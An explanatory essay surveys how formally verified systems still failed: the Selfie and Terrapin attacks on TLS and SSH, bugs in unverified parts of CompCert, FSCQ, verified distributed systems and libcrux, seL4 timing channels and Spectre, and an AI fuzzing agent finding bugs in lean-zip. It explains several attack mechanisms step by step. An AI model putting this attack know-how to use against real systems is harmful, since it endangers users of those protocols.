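TLS secures connections such as those used for web and email. Version 1.3 was the first that its designers developed alongside security proofs. These included proofs by hand, automated proofs in Dolev–Yao-style models, and computer-assisted proofs about real cryptography.

A TLS server normally identifies itself with a certificate. Two parties who already share a secret key can use that key instead, since only someone who holds it can produce valid messages. *Selfie* (Drucker and Gueron, 2019) showed that this reasoning can fail when the parties obtained their key outside TLS. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a key, and Alice's machine acts as both client and server, as machines do in a peer-to-peer network. When Alice opens a connection to Bob, an attacker can send her messages back to her own server. Her server holds the same key, so it answers correctly,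 and Alice concludes that she has reached Bob. Drucker and Gueron demonstrated this on OpenSSL, a widely used TLS implementation. The root cause resembles that of Lowe's attack, because TLS does not require every message to identify its sender and receiver explicitly.

*Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (Kobeissi, 2019) gives two reasons why the proofs missed the Selfie attack. Kobeissi had co-written one of the analyses, for which his team built two kinds of model. The first treated messages as symbols, and its specification was too weak because it counted authentication as correct whether the key connected the client to the server or to itself. The second dealt with real cryptography and assumed that each key belonged to exactly one client and one server. This assumption about the environment was wrong because the TLS standard did not require it.

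The one-client, one-server rule is also one of the repairs Drucker and Gueron recommend. Kobeissi admits that his team had built this defence against Selfie into the model by accident, much as the idealised messages of 1989 already contained Lowe's repair. He doubts that anyone could enforce the rule in practice and prefers their other recommendation, to use external keys only together with server certificates. Drucker and Gueron also extended one of the proof models to state the missing assumption, and revised the guarantees for external keys to match.

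### A counter that did not start at zero

By 2016, models of SSH had become more realistic, but they still covered only what happens after the handshake. *Terrapin Attack* (Bäumer, Brinkmann and Schwenk, 2023) showed that an attacker could interfere during the handshake and delete packets from the beginning of the encrypted connection without either side noticing.

The attack combines two flaws. The server signs only selected parts of the handshake, so an attacker can insert an optional message that only advances the receiver's count. SSH also doesn't reset the counts when encryption begins. Suppose the server has sent two packets and the client has received both. The attacker inserts a third, so the client's count is now 3 while the server's is still 2. The server then sends the message that switches on encryption, which brings the client's count to 4 and the server's to 3. The server gives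 its first encrypted packet the number 3, and the attacker deletes it. The next packet has the number 4, which equals the client's count, so the tag matches.

An attacker might, for example, delete the packet that tells the client which optional features the server supports. Without that packet, the client may use older signature algorithms or fail to turn on a defence that hides the timing of keystrokes. In the AsyncSSH library, which had additional faults, an attacker with an account on the same server could log the victim in to a session that the attacker controlled.

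Bäumer and colleagues found that 71.6% of SSH servers on the internet supported an affected encryption mode. The affected modes were mostly newer ones, including ChaCha20-Poly1305, which OpenSSH had made its default in 2015. Albrecht, Degabriele and colleagues had proved that mode and two others secure, but their proof assumed that the counters on both sides start at zero when encryption begins. Any shared starting number would have been safe, but the assumption also ruled out an attacker who could make the two numbers differ. Readers could hardly have spotted this assumption, because the paper left the detailed descriptions of the encryption schemes to a separate work. The proof by Bellare and colleagues contained the same assumption.

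David Cadé and Bruno Blanchet's computer-assisted analysis of SSH let the attacker control the packet sequence numbers, but only by accident. Their tool could not store a changing counter, so their model took the numbers from outside. The model was realistic enough to expose the problem, but they had set out to prove that the server is genuine and the session key secret, and their specification did not cover whether packets could go missing.

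*Formally Modeling the Terrapin Attack on SSH* (Schwenk, Bäumer and Brinkmann, 2026) shows that an SSH encryption mode can resist the Terrapin attack and still be insecure. The paper defines a game in which the attacker may set the sequence number, then examines whether each mode still protects the integrity of the connection. It considers attackers who see only encrypted data, who also know the messages, or who can choose them.

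| Encryption mode | Sees only encrypted data | Knows the messages | Chooses the messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChaCha20-Poly1305 | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Tag computed from the encrypted data | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Counter mode, tag computed from the message | Secure | Broken | Broken |
| CBC, tag computed from the message | Secure | Secure | Broken |
| AES-GCM | Secure | Secure | Secure |

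The counter-mode row concerns the scheme Paterson and Watson analysed in 2010. They proved confidentiality against an attacker who could not set the sequence number, so the new result does not contradict their theorem. The last entry in the CBC row comes from an attack that nobody had described before.

These results are about a model that, as Schwenk and colleagues acknowledge, omits the application using the connection. This makes some modes look less secure than they are in practice. For certain modes in the second row, deleting a packet garbles the next one, and the application will usually fail when it receives the garbled data. The 2023 paper had therefore rated the attack on those modes as hard to exploit.

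### Did the breaks improve the proofs?

People who write these proofs have a reasonable answer to the charge of false assurance. Kobeissi argues that a published verification result always states which message flows and kinds of attack it covers, and that none of the TLS 1.3 studies claimed to exclude an attack like Selfie. The studies concentrated on, and helped remove, faults that had wrecked earlier versions of TLS, such as weak cryptography and badly defined protocol states. In the remaining case, a client talks to itself, and he expects the application to break down almost immediately when that happens. That seems right for ordinary web browsing, but it is less convincing for the peer-to-peer networks that Drucker and Gueron had in mind, where every machine is built to answer the kind of request it sends.

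His point about scope also fits some cases better than others. Readers could learn from the 2003 SSH draft that the proof left out the handshake, but they could not have learned from the 2016 paper that its proof needed both counters to start at zero.

The models improved after each break. Researchers added fragmented data to the SSH proofs after 2009 and repeated nonces to the WPA2 proofs after 2017, and they used the 2026 model of SSH to find a weakness that no attacker had yet demonstrated. Users benefited more slowly. In a scan of the internet in late 2015, Albrecht and colleagues counted about a million servers still vulnerable to some form of the 2009 attack.

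Verification researchers also caught one fault of this kind before it reached users. In 2015 Cédric Fournet, writing for miTLS, a project to build a verified TLS implementation, warned the designers of TLS 1.3 that an attacker could manipulate the sequence numbers in their draft and delete the first encrypted packets. The designers changed the draft so that the numbers reset to zero whenever new keys come into use. SSH had the same weakness, but nobody published it for another eight years.

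## What went wrong in verified compilers, kernels and file systems?

The proofs about SSH and Wi-Fi concerned designs, which programmers then implemented by hand. For compilers, kernels and file systems, researchers have written machine-checked proofs about the programs themselves. Those proofs have held up well, and nearly all the problems have come from unverified code next to the proved code or from incomplete descriptions of the hardware.

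### A compiler under random testing

CompCert, a compiler for most of C, has a machine-checked proof in Coq (now called Rocq) that it translates programs faithfully. According to *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022), the theorem is roughly that if CompCert compiles a program, and the program runs without undefined behaviour, then the assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.

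The theorem covers only programs that the compiler accepts and whose behavior the C standard defines. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it, though users would soon notice, just as a function that always returned an empty list would satisfy a specification of sorting that required only ordered output. The second condition is easier to overlook, and it means the theorem guarantees nothing about a program that overflows a signed sum or writes past the end of an array, since the standard leaves both undefined.

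Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested CompCert and ten other compilers with a method that did not depend on any proof. Their tool, Csmith, generates a random C program that ends by printing a checksum of its variables. The testers compile the program with several compilers, run the results and compare the checksums. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler has a bug, and it is usually one whose result differs from the majority. This works only if the program has a single correct meaning, so Csmith must avoid 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 more cases in which the C standard leaves the compiler a choice. It does so partly by analysing the program while generating it and partly by wrapping risky arithmetic in checks.

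In three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Many of these only made the compiler crash, but 29 of the GCC bugs and 66 of the LLVM bugs were more dangerous because they made the compiler produce a wrong program.

CompCert had wrong-code bugs too. The first came from a function containing this line:

`return -1 <= (1 && x);`

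The part in brackets is always 0 or 1, so −1 is smaller and the function should return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC processors generated code that returned 0 because it treated the comparison as unsigned, which converts −1 to 4,294,967,295 in 32-bit arithmetic. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the source code for the verified part. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to cover this kind of conversion.

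Two other bugs exposed a gap in the specification itself. They led CompCert to generate instructions like this one:

`stwu r1, -44432(r1)`

CompCert generated a PowerPC instruction to reserve 44,432 bytes of working memory for a function. The instruction stores the size as a negative offset in 16 bits, so the offset cannot go below −32,768. CompCert's formal model of PowerPC assembly omitted this limit and therefore allowed the instruction. The developers had assumed that the assembler, a separate, unverified program that turns assembly text into binary, would reject any number that did not fit. It did, so users got an error message instead of a faulty program.

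After about six CPU-years of testing, the 2011 development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a wrong-code bug. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026), which describes the use of CompCert in safety systems for nuclear plants, cites random-testing studies as confirming that its bug rate is orders of magnitude below that of ordinary compilers. The raw counts from 2011 would not support that claim, since Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert and 29 in GCC, a factor of about five. The bug hunt was also not a controlled comparison, because most of the effort went into GCC and LLVM, and Csmith did not yet generate floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamic memory.

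The location of the bugs is better evidence. Yang and colleagues found 49 of the GCC bugs and 75 of the LLVM bugs in the middle end, which optimises the program. A typical one came from a faulty check on whether an optimisation was safe. The proof of CompCert covers those checks, and Csmith found no middle-end bugs in CompCert.

### What CompCert still takes on trust

Monniaux and Six (2021), in *Simple, Light, Yet Formally Verified, Global Common Subexpression Elimination*, list what a user of CompCert has to trust besides the proof. The list includes:

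- Coq's logic, and the tools that turn the verified compiler into an executable program
- the formal description of C
- the front end
- the code that expands certain shorthand operations into real assembly instructions
- agreement with other compilers about how functions pass values to each other

Monniaux and Boulmé went through the bugs fixed in CompCert and two variants of it. Most were at the very end of the process, where unverified code expands and prints the assembly instructions, and none were in the verified parts. Proof experts pay a lot of attention to bugs in Coq itself, which seems reasonable because someone finds a critical one once a year on average, but none of the bugs in this review came from Coq or from the step that produces the executable.

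One of these bugs was serious. CompCert treats copying a block of memory as a single operation until the end of compilation, when unverified code replaces it with real instructions. The replacement depends on which registers (small storage slots in the processor) hold the addresses. A faulty check for whether two of these registers were the same made CompCert produce wrong code on four processor families, and compilation, assembly and linking all finished without a warning. Another bug put the operands of a rarely used multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order when printing it. In CompCert-KVX, a variant for Kalray's processors, the code that prints instructions wrote "and" instead of "nand", which inverts every bit of the result.

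Some errors in the specification did no harm but could have. Each shorthand operation comes with a list of the registers it overwrites, and on several processors the lists were incomplete. CompCert happened to keep nothing important in the registers left off the lists. But a developer could have added a standard optimisation for functions that call no others and ended up with a compiler that generated wrong code, and all the proofs would still have gone through because they relied on the faulty lists.

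CompCert-KVX's model of Kalray's processors contained an assumption that matched the manual but was false. The processors have a special load instruction that returns 0 when the address is invalid, where a normal load would stop the program. The model therefore also returned 0 for an invalid address. However, CompCert treats an address just past the end of a variable as invalid, while the processor checks only whether the address is in a page of memory that the program may use. An address just past a variable usually is in such a page, so a real load from it would return whatever was stored there. The developers fixed the model by making the result undefined, so that no proof could rely on it.

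The boundary between what CompCert proves and what it assumes can be rather arbitrary. If the processor or a library routine divides integers, CompCert assumes that the division is correct. Someone has to prove it correct only if CompCert expands the division into simpler steps itself. Monniaux and Boulmé defend this by arguing that hardware and established libraries have had far more testing than a new expansion would.

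They want systematic tests of every case in the printing and expansion code, and a way to check the assembly model against real processors. They also propose moving some of the case distinctions into the verified part of the compiler. Users can help by using only the features that the proof covers. According to *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, the core of the nuclear system strictly avoids CompCert's unproved extensions.

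### A verified file system that lost data

FSCQ failed in a similar place. Its developers used Coq to prove that the file system stays consistent even if the computer crashes during an operation. This is hard to guarantee because a crash can interrupt a sequence of disk writes at any point, and the recovery procedure must then restore a state that the specification allows.

In 2018 Jayashree Mohan and colleagues tested FSCQ alongside ordinary Linux file systems. Their tools run short sequences of file operations, simulate a crash, and check whether the data that should be on disk survived. FSCQ lost data after a program called `fdatasync`, which is supposed to force a file's contents onto the disk before the program continues.

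The mistake was in unverified code connecting the verified file system, which runs as a Haskell program, to code written in C. The theorem about the verified part still held, but anyone saving a file also relies on the connecting code. A crash test of the whole system found the mistake, and running it didn't require knowing which parts were verified.

### A kernel proof without a clock

The makers of seL4, the best-known verified kernel, don't compile it with CompCert, a verified C compiler. Gernot Heiser, seL4's lead designer, argues that CompCert would not complete the chain of proofs, because the two projects use different logics and may make different assumptions about what C programs mean. Both proofs could then be correct without together showing that the compiled kernel is correct. In a passage that Monniaux and Boulmé quote, he prefers to compile with GCC and then check that the particular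 output matches the source, a method called translation validation.

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the machine and keeps other programs apart. In its first proof, published in 2009, Gerwin Klein and colleagues showed that the C code follows an abstract model of the kernel, while assuming that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code and the hardware were correct. Later work extended the chain in both directions. As Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, summarise it, machine-checked proofs now show that the binary program is correct with respect to the model, and that the model enforces integrity and confidentiality. So a program cannot change or read data that the kernel's access rules put out of its reach.

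The seL4 confidentiality proof rules out storage channels, in which one program leaves information somewhere for another to read. According to a footnote in the paper, the proof covers only the parts of the machine that the kernel touches. It does not cover timing channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, seL4's verification does not model time.

The most familiar timing channel uses the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that keeps copies of recently used data. Suppose two programs, a sender and a receiver, take turns on the same processor and are not supposed to communicate. The receiver fills the cache with its own data. The sender then runs and displaces some of that data. When the receiver runs again, it times how long each item takes to read, and the slow ones are those the sender displaced. This is a covert channel if the sender displaces the data deliberately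 to communicate, and a side channel if the sender is an ordinary program whose memory use depends on a secret key.

Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, combines cache timing with speculative execution, in which a processor saves time by predicting which way a program will branch and running ahead. Suppose a program reads item number x from a list only if x is within the list's length, then uses the value to choose an entry in a table. An attacker supplies an x far outside the list. The processor predicts that the check will pass, reads a secret byte beyond the list, say 42, and fetches entry 42 of the table. When the check fails, the processor discards the results, but entry 42 is still in the cache, and the attacker can identify it by timing a read of each entry.

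Spectre does not violate the instruction-set specification, which defines what each instruction does to registers and memory. After the processor discards a wrong guess, registers and memory hold the values the specification requires. A proof that uses such a specification as its model of the hardware cannot rule out Spectre, because the forbidden read never happens in the model.

### Closing the channels one at a time

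Under time protection, as Ge and colleagues define it, the kernel must prevent leaks through timing, just as it already prevents programs from reading each other's memory. They built time protection into an experimental version of seL4.

The first is to clear a resource whenever the processor switches between programs that must stay apart. The second is to divide the resource permanently. A large cache can store data from a given page of memory only in certain positions, which the researchers call the page's colour. If two programs receive pages of different colours, neither can displace the other's data. The number of colours is

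S / (w × P)

where S is the size of the cache, w is the number of alternative places in which it can keep an item, and P is the size of a page. On the Intel processor they tested, the second-level cache holds 256 KiB with 8 places per item, and pages are 4 KiB, so there are 8 colours. The first-level cache holds 32 KiB with the same 8 places, which leaves one colour and nothing to divide. The kernel therefore has to clear that cache at every switch.

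Clearing introduces another channel, because it takes longer when the previous program has changed a lot of data. The kernel has to wait until the worst-case clearing time has passed before it runs the next program.

The kernel's own code also leaked information. In one test, two programs had separately coloured memory but shared a kernel. The sender made one of three system calls or did nothing, and the receiver watched which parts of the cache the kernel had used. This leaked 0.79 bits every two milliseconds, or 395 bits a second. When Ge and colleagues gave each program its own copy of the kernel, the leak fell to 0.0006 bits per attempt, which they regard as closed or negligible. Colouring also stopped a spy program on one core from following the secret-key calculations of the encryption program GnuPG on another.

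One channel stayed open on the Intel processor, although the leak through its second-level cache fell from 2.7 bits to 0.05 bits per observation. The researchers suspect the prefetcher, a circuit that fetches data it expects a program to need soon. Turning off the data prefetcher cut the leak to 0.0064 bits, still slightly more than they would expect from measurement noise alone. The protection added modest overhead. Switching between protected programs took about 30 microseconds, compared with 271 for clearing every cache, and most of the benchmark programs ran less than 2% slower on the Intel machine.

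These are measurements, and the paper acknowledges that sampled data can never prove the absence of a leak. A proof would need a model of the hardware that includes the features causing the delays. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) formalises time protection and the hardware mechanisms it needs, in a form that researchers can connect to seL4's existing proofs about information flow. It also reports that current hardware lacks the mechanisms to close the channels completely. The proof would therefore depend on processor makers guaranteeing those mechanisms, which they have not yet done.

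Others have begun to verify processors against such a promise. *Granite* (2026) presents a machine-checked method for proving that a processor's circuit design obeys a contract covering both what each instruction does and what its execution can leak. The contract is about 700 lines long and describes part of RISC-V, an open instruction set. Anyone relying on the processor proof alone has to trust the contract. If someone also proves a program secure under the same contract, the two proofs can be combined, and users no longer have to trust the contract. They still have to trust the model of memory and the definition of what an adversary can observe, among other things.

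### Checking the specification of Arm's secure firmware

Arm's Confidential Computing Architecture (CCA) raises the more basic problem of whether the specification is right even about ordinary behaviour. CCA is meant to protect certain virtual machines, called realms, from the hypervisor, the software that runs them and can normally read everything in them. The hypervisor still decides how much memory and processor time each realm gets, but it has to send its requests to a small piece of firmware called the Realm Management Monitor.

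A mistake in the monitor could expose every realm on the machine, so it has been checked unusually thoroughly. Researchers used Coq to verify an early prototype, including its C and assembly code. Arm's engineers combined interactive proof with model checking to check both the specification and a prototype implementation.

The specification consists largely of conditions for individual commands. *Verifying components of Arm Confidential Computing Architecture with ESBMC* (2024) gives a draft example, the command that hands a block of memory to the realms. Before the command runs, the block must be marked "undelegated" and belong to the ordinary, non-secure part of memory. Afterwards, it must be marked "delegated" and belong to the realm part. Although each command looks simple enough to check by eye, the protection depends on how all the commands work together, including when a hostile hypervisor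 sends them in an order nobody intended.

The paper applies a second tool, the model checker ESBMC, to firmware that had already been formally verified. ESBMC found further specification failures within a reasonable time, and the paper warns that relying on a single verification tool can leave bugs unnoticed. Such a failure means that the code and the specification disagree, and an engineer must still work out which is wrong. A second tool helps because it may interpret the code differently or explore cases the first skipped. It cannot help with a condition missing from the specification, because both tools check the code against the same specification.

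## Where were the bugs in verified servers and cryptographic libraries?

Most of the bugs were in unproved code that connects a verified program to the network, the disk or the processor, much as with CompCert. But researchers also found specifications that were wrong, and a false lemma that a build system had accepted without checking.

### Three verified distributed systems

A distributed system runs on several computers, so it has to handle messages that arrive late, twice or not at all. Many such systems copy their data to several servers, called replicas, so that the service keeps running if one crashes. The replicas follow a protocol to stay in agreement, and programmers often get these protocols wrong.

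Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes. All three had machine-checked proofs about the servers' actual code. The team read the code and the specifications, and ran the servers while a tool duplicated packets, reordered them and made disk operations fail. They found 16 bugs:

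| System | What its developers set out to prove | Bugs in shim layer | Bugs in verification tools | Bugs in specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | Replicas behave like a single server, and requests eventually get answers | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Verdi | Replicas behave like a single server | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Chapar | Nobody sees an effect without being able to see its cause | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The shim layer is the unproved code between the verified program and the operating system. It sends packets and writes files for the program. Nine of its eleven bugs made servers crash or hang. None of the 16 bugs was in a protocol, although the team looked specifically for protocol bugs.

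Chapar's property is called causal consistency, and a single repeated packet could break it. Chapar stores values under names, and in this test three clients use three different servers:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under the name `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers A's first update to client C's server a second time.
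4. Client C reads "Reply" under `key-effect`, but "NA" under `key`.

C can see the reply but not the request that caused it. Before a Chapar server applies an update, it checks that it has already applied all the causally preceding ones. If an old update arrives again, it passes this check, so the server reapplies it and overwrites "Request".

The algorithm assumes a reliable network, but Chapar sent its updates by UDP, an internet protocol that can lose, repeat or reorder packets. The environment assumption W was therefore false on any ordinary network. A lost packet also blocked later updates, because the server held back every update that depended on the missing one. The developers correctly replied that causal consistency holds whenever the communication properties in their model hold, and they suggested ensuring those properties by acknowledging packets or no longer using UDP.

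Several of Verdi's bugs appeared when a server recovered from a crash. The server saved a snapshot of its data after every 1,000 events, but it erased the old snapshot before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash in between lost data. If a recovering server could not open its snapshot, perhaps only because it had too many files open, it continued without the earlier operations, as if no snapshot existed.

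One Verdi crash occurred inside code that Coq had generated from a verified function. The function lists the log entries a lagging replica has missed, calling itself once for each entry. When a replica had missed more than 500,000 requests, these calls used up the memory available for them and the leading server crashed. The proof covered which entries the function returns but did not model memory. Fonseca and colleagues count this as a shim-layer bug because the runtime ran out of a resource.

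### A server that could count twice

IronFleet had no shim-layer bugs, and it also had the fewest unverified components. Its gap was in the specification.

Suppose a client asks a server to add 1 to a counter and gets no reply. The client can't tell whether the request was lost or the server carried it out and the reply was lost, so it sends the request again. If the server carries out both copies, the counter goes up by 2. Servers usually prevent this by numbering each client's requests and ignoring repeats. The result is called exactly-once execution.

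IronFleet's server ignored repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the feature by changing seven lines of the server, and the altered server still passed verification. They then combined the specification with the one for IronFleet's example counter and obtained a machine-checked proof that a single operation could leave the counter at any value.

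The developers confirmed the omission but did not consider it a bug. They had known about it, they did not understand the property to include exactly-once execution, and an application could filter out repeats itself. They added a comment to the source code to make this clear. Their position is defensible, but the comment was needed, because even Fonseca and colleagues, who were reading the specification to find faults, say the omission was not obvious to them at first.

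Chapar's specification bug was a vacuous check in an example program. In the program, one client uploads a photo and then posts the word "Uploaded", and anyone who sees the post should also be able to see the photo. The check ran only if the post read "Uploaded", but it tested whether the post was empty, so it could never fail. The developers agreed to test the photo instead.

The bugs in IronFleet's verification tools were cruder. The build tool ran the verifier on each file and read its output. If the underlying prover crashed, the verifier printed its usual summary followed by a crash message, but the build tool stopped reading after the summary. It would then accept any program, including one that asserted something false. The team noticed the bug because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries, so the prover could not start.

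For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. Three of those were in LogCabin and etcd, which implement the Raft protocol, as Verdi does. Raft has a published paper proof, but programmers evidently still implemented it wrongly. The team warns against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems have far more features and users. The absence of protocol bugs in the verified systems is still good evidence for the method, because a mistake in proved code can survive only if the specification or the verifier contains a matching mistake.

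### A wrong constant and a false lemma

Cryptographic libraries supply the encryption and signatures that other programs rely on. The company Cryspen wrote one, libcrux, in Rust. The tool hax translates parts of the Rust code into F*, a language for writing proofs, and F* uses an automatic solver to check them against a specification. Libcrux includes ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys that should resist quantum computers.

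Kobeissi's *Verification Theatre* (2026), a preprint he revised heavily in June, reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, a related library for encrypting messages to a public key. Nine were in unverified code and four were in specifications and proofs. The revised preprint names the developer as CE Labs, which Cryspen spun off in June (Cryspen, *Announcing CE Labs*, 2026).

One of the nine was a counter overflow in hpke-rs. The library computed each message's nonce from a 32-bit counter that silently returned to 0 after 2³² messages. The nonces then repeated, with much the same consequences as in WPA2. RustSec's *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) rates the bug critical, but an application sending 1,000 messages a second in one session would take about 50 days to trigger it.

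The clearest of the specification errors concerns rounding. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3,328 into d bits. The recipient turns a compressed number y back into an approximation of the original by computing 3,329y / 2ᵈ and rounding to the nearest whole number. Integer division rounds down, so one adds half the divisor first:

⌊(3329y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋

The libcrux specification for decompression had 1,664 in place of 2ᵈ⁻¹. The constant 1,664 is correct for compression, which divides by 3,329, and someone seems to have copied it from that function, which appears just above. With d = 4 and y = 1, the correct answer is 3,337/16 rounded down, or 208, but the specification gives 4,993/16 rounded down, or 312. With the same d, it decompresses 0 to 104 instead of 0.

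*We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, from Kobeissi's firm Symbolic Software, overstates this a little. It claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that ML-KEM uses, but that is true for only four of them. For d = 11, the formulas disagree on 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs and agree on the rest, including 0 and 1.

The Rust code had the right constant, so the mistake in the specification caused no wrong results. But F* never compared the code with the specification, because the build files were set to "admit" the relevant proofs, which means accepting them unchecked. An attempt to complete the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake. A second error in the same specification, a missing conversion step during encryption, also left the Rust code unaffected and went unnoticed for the same reason.

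The false proof was about unpacking 12-bit numbers from a string of bytes. A lemma stated that every unpacked number fits in 1 bit, but the numbers range from 0 to 4,095. The lemma looks like a copy of the one for 1-bit numbers with the bound left unchanged. A developer had added it in a change labelled "remove admit", meant to replace an unchecked step with a real proof. However, the default build skipped the solver for this file because it was on a list of slow modules. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automated check that turned the solver back on.

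Kobeissi sorts the thirteen vulnerabilities into five types. Red Sky Alliance's *When Computer-Proven Security Leaves Room for Doubt* summarises them roughly as follows:

- A processor-specific instruction behaves differently from its model in the proof.
- The code that calls a verified function leaves out a required check or mishandles an error.
- The specification is consistent but omits something that users need, such as a rule that each message has only one valid form of signature.
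- The code that joins verified pieces together uses them in the wrong order or picks the wrong variable.
- The specification or the proof itself is wrong.

An example of the first type is an Arm fallback for machines that lack a certain instruction. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) records that the fallback passed the wrong arguments and so produced wrong secret keys and invalid signatures.

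### What both sides accept

Karthikeyan Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied for the company in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026). He accepts that libcrux had bugs in unverified code, and admits that he introduced the Arm bug himself. He says the same thing has happened over a decade of such projects. HACL*, an older library he worked on, has 245,000 lines of verified F* code and about 1,800 lines of unverified C stubs. In nine years, most of the bugs users found were in the stubs, and the developers twice found errors in the specifications.

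The two sides also agree on several bugs. In advisories that the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) reproduces, Cryspen credits Kobeissi with first reporting a crash on failed decryption and a repeated step in generating signature keys. GCVE lists a similar credit for the counter bug in hpke-rs.

Bhargavan wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. Symbolic Software replied the same day that the wrong constant, the missing conversion and the false lemma were bugs in verified code. These were not bugs in the running code. The first two were errors in the specification, but the Rust code was right in both cases, and nobody has shown that it unpacked 12-bit numbers wrongly. However, F* had not checked the proofs concerned, so it is hard to call those proofs verified.

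Kobeissi's complaint about labelling is harder to answer. Cryspen's status file listed the unpacking module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the module gave its status as "Lax", meaning only partly checked. Cryspen's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) also described the serialization code, which does the unpacking, as formally verified. Bhargavan wrote that all the code must be reverified for every proposed change. If Symbolic Software has read the build files correctly, that was true only in the sense that F* ran on every module, sometimes with the solver's checks switched off. Bhargavan also said that Cryspen had begun revising its documentation to describe the guarantees more precisely.

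Both sides have a commercial interest in the dispute. Cryspen sells expertise around its libraries, and its *libcrux library* promotes libcrux as high assurance. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, sells security work and has its own ML-KEM code. It has also released a direct competitor to hpke-rs, which it advertises by comparing the two libraries' speeds. But anyone can check the disputed constants in public files, and some of the firm's results favour Cryspen. In tests of ML-KEM libraries, Symbolic Software (2026) found that version 0.0.8 of libcrux passed all 54 tests that it could run.

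Kobeissi contrasts Cryspen's practice with that of Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose verified cryptography has the same kinds of gap. According to Red Sky Alliance's summary, AWS states that its proofs cover only parts of its libraries, reruns them on every change and keeps machine-readable records of what they cover. Slides from Amazon Web Services (2026) give the scope of the proofs for mlkem-native, an ML-KEM library. A model checker produced 191 proofs of memory safety and type safety for the C code. Another 36 proofs, in the proof assistant HOL Light, cover the assembly code, including whether it also computes the right result. A wrong rounding constant in the C code could therefore go undetected by all of these proofs, but the slides give readers enough information to know that.

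### Does the checked model match the Rust program?

Kobeissi's next preprint is about hax, the translator. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* describes five small programs he wrote to expose differences between the Rust code and what F* can prove about it. The programs are demonstrations, not faults in libcrux.

The cipher ChaCha20 repeatedly rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places. The F* library specified only that rotation takes two numbers and returns a number. F* would also accept a version that rotated by 15, 11, 7 and 6 places, which would be a weak cipher. Tests against published examples would catch the change.

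Another program uses a command that makes F* accept a statement without proof. The program sets a bit to 1 and then assumes that the bit is 0. Anything follows from a contradiction, so F* accepts every later claim in that function, and the proof is vacuous. A reviewer can search for such commands, but would have more trouble noticing that the definition of rotation is missing from a library.

Kobeissi concedes that hax does verify simple functions with bounded loops and precise specifications. In those cases, F* checks for overflow and rejects code that does not produce its stated result.

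### A compression library proved in Lean

lean-zip is a library for compressing files, written and verified in Lean. According to *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), Kim Morrison, a core developer of Lean, built it in about two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool that contributed some 650 accepted changes. In its main theorem, compressing any data under one gibibyte and then decompressing it returns the original.

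By Gerhart and Yelowitz's absurd program test, the round-trip theorem is weak, since a "compression" library that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it. lean-zip has further proofs about the compression format, but the more important limit for security is that the round-trip theorem applies only to data lean-zip compressed itself. It does not cover what happens when someone opens a damaged or malicious file.

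*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend in April 2026 when an AI agent attacked lean-zip with malicious files. The agent used fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of altered inputs. The experimenter had removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent would not know the code was verified. After 105 million runs, the agent had found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but two bugs in code the proofs did not cover.

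The more serious one was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program needs to run. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum wraps round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and tried to read far more data into them, which can overwrite other memory. A 156-byte ZIP file could trigger this if the size recorded for its contents was 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes. The runtime is part of the trusted computing base, so the bug affected any Lean program that read a file in this way, whatever its developers had proved.

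The other bug was a denial-of-service vulnerability in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser. The parser read a size from the file's header and tried to allocate that much memory without checking the size against the file's actual length. A tiny file with a header size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had written a theorem about the parser, so the bug violated no specification.

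Weissenbacher (2026) argued that a missing specification is a failure of validation, which means checking that a specification captures what people want, and not of verification. The compiler researcher John Regehr replied that he did not find the distinction very helpful in this case. The distinction helps a developer decide what to fix, since no further work on the existing proofs would have exposed the bug. But Regehr has a point about how people advertise such software. Slides from June (Lean, 2026) still present the code as proved correct, with a theorem that now lets the caller choose the size limit.

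The runtime bug did not affect the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, but the kernel had a separate bug that summer. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. It exploited a mistake in how the kernel handled certain nested definitions. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a plain falsehood, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after his report.

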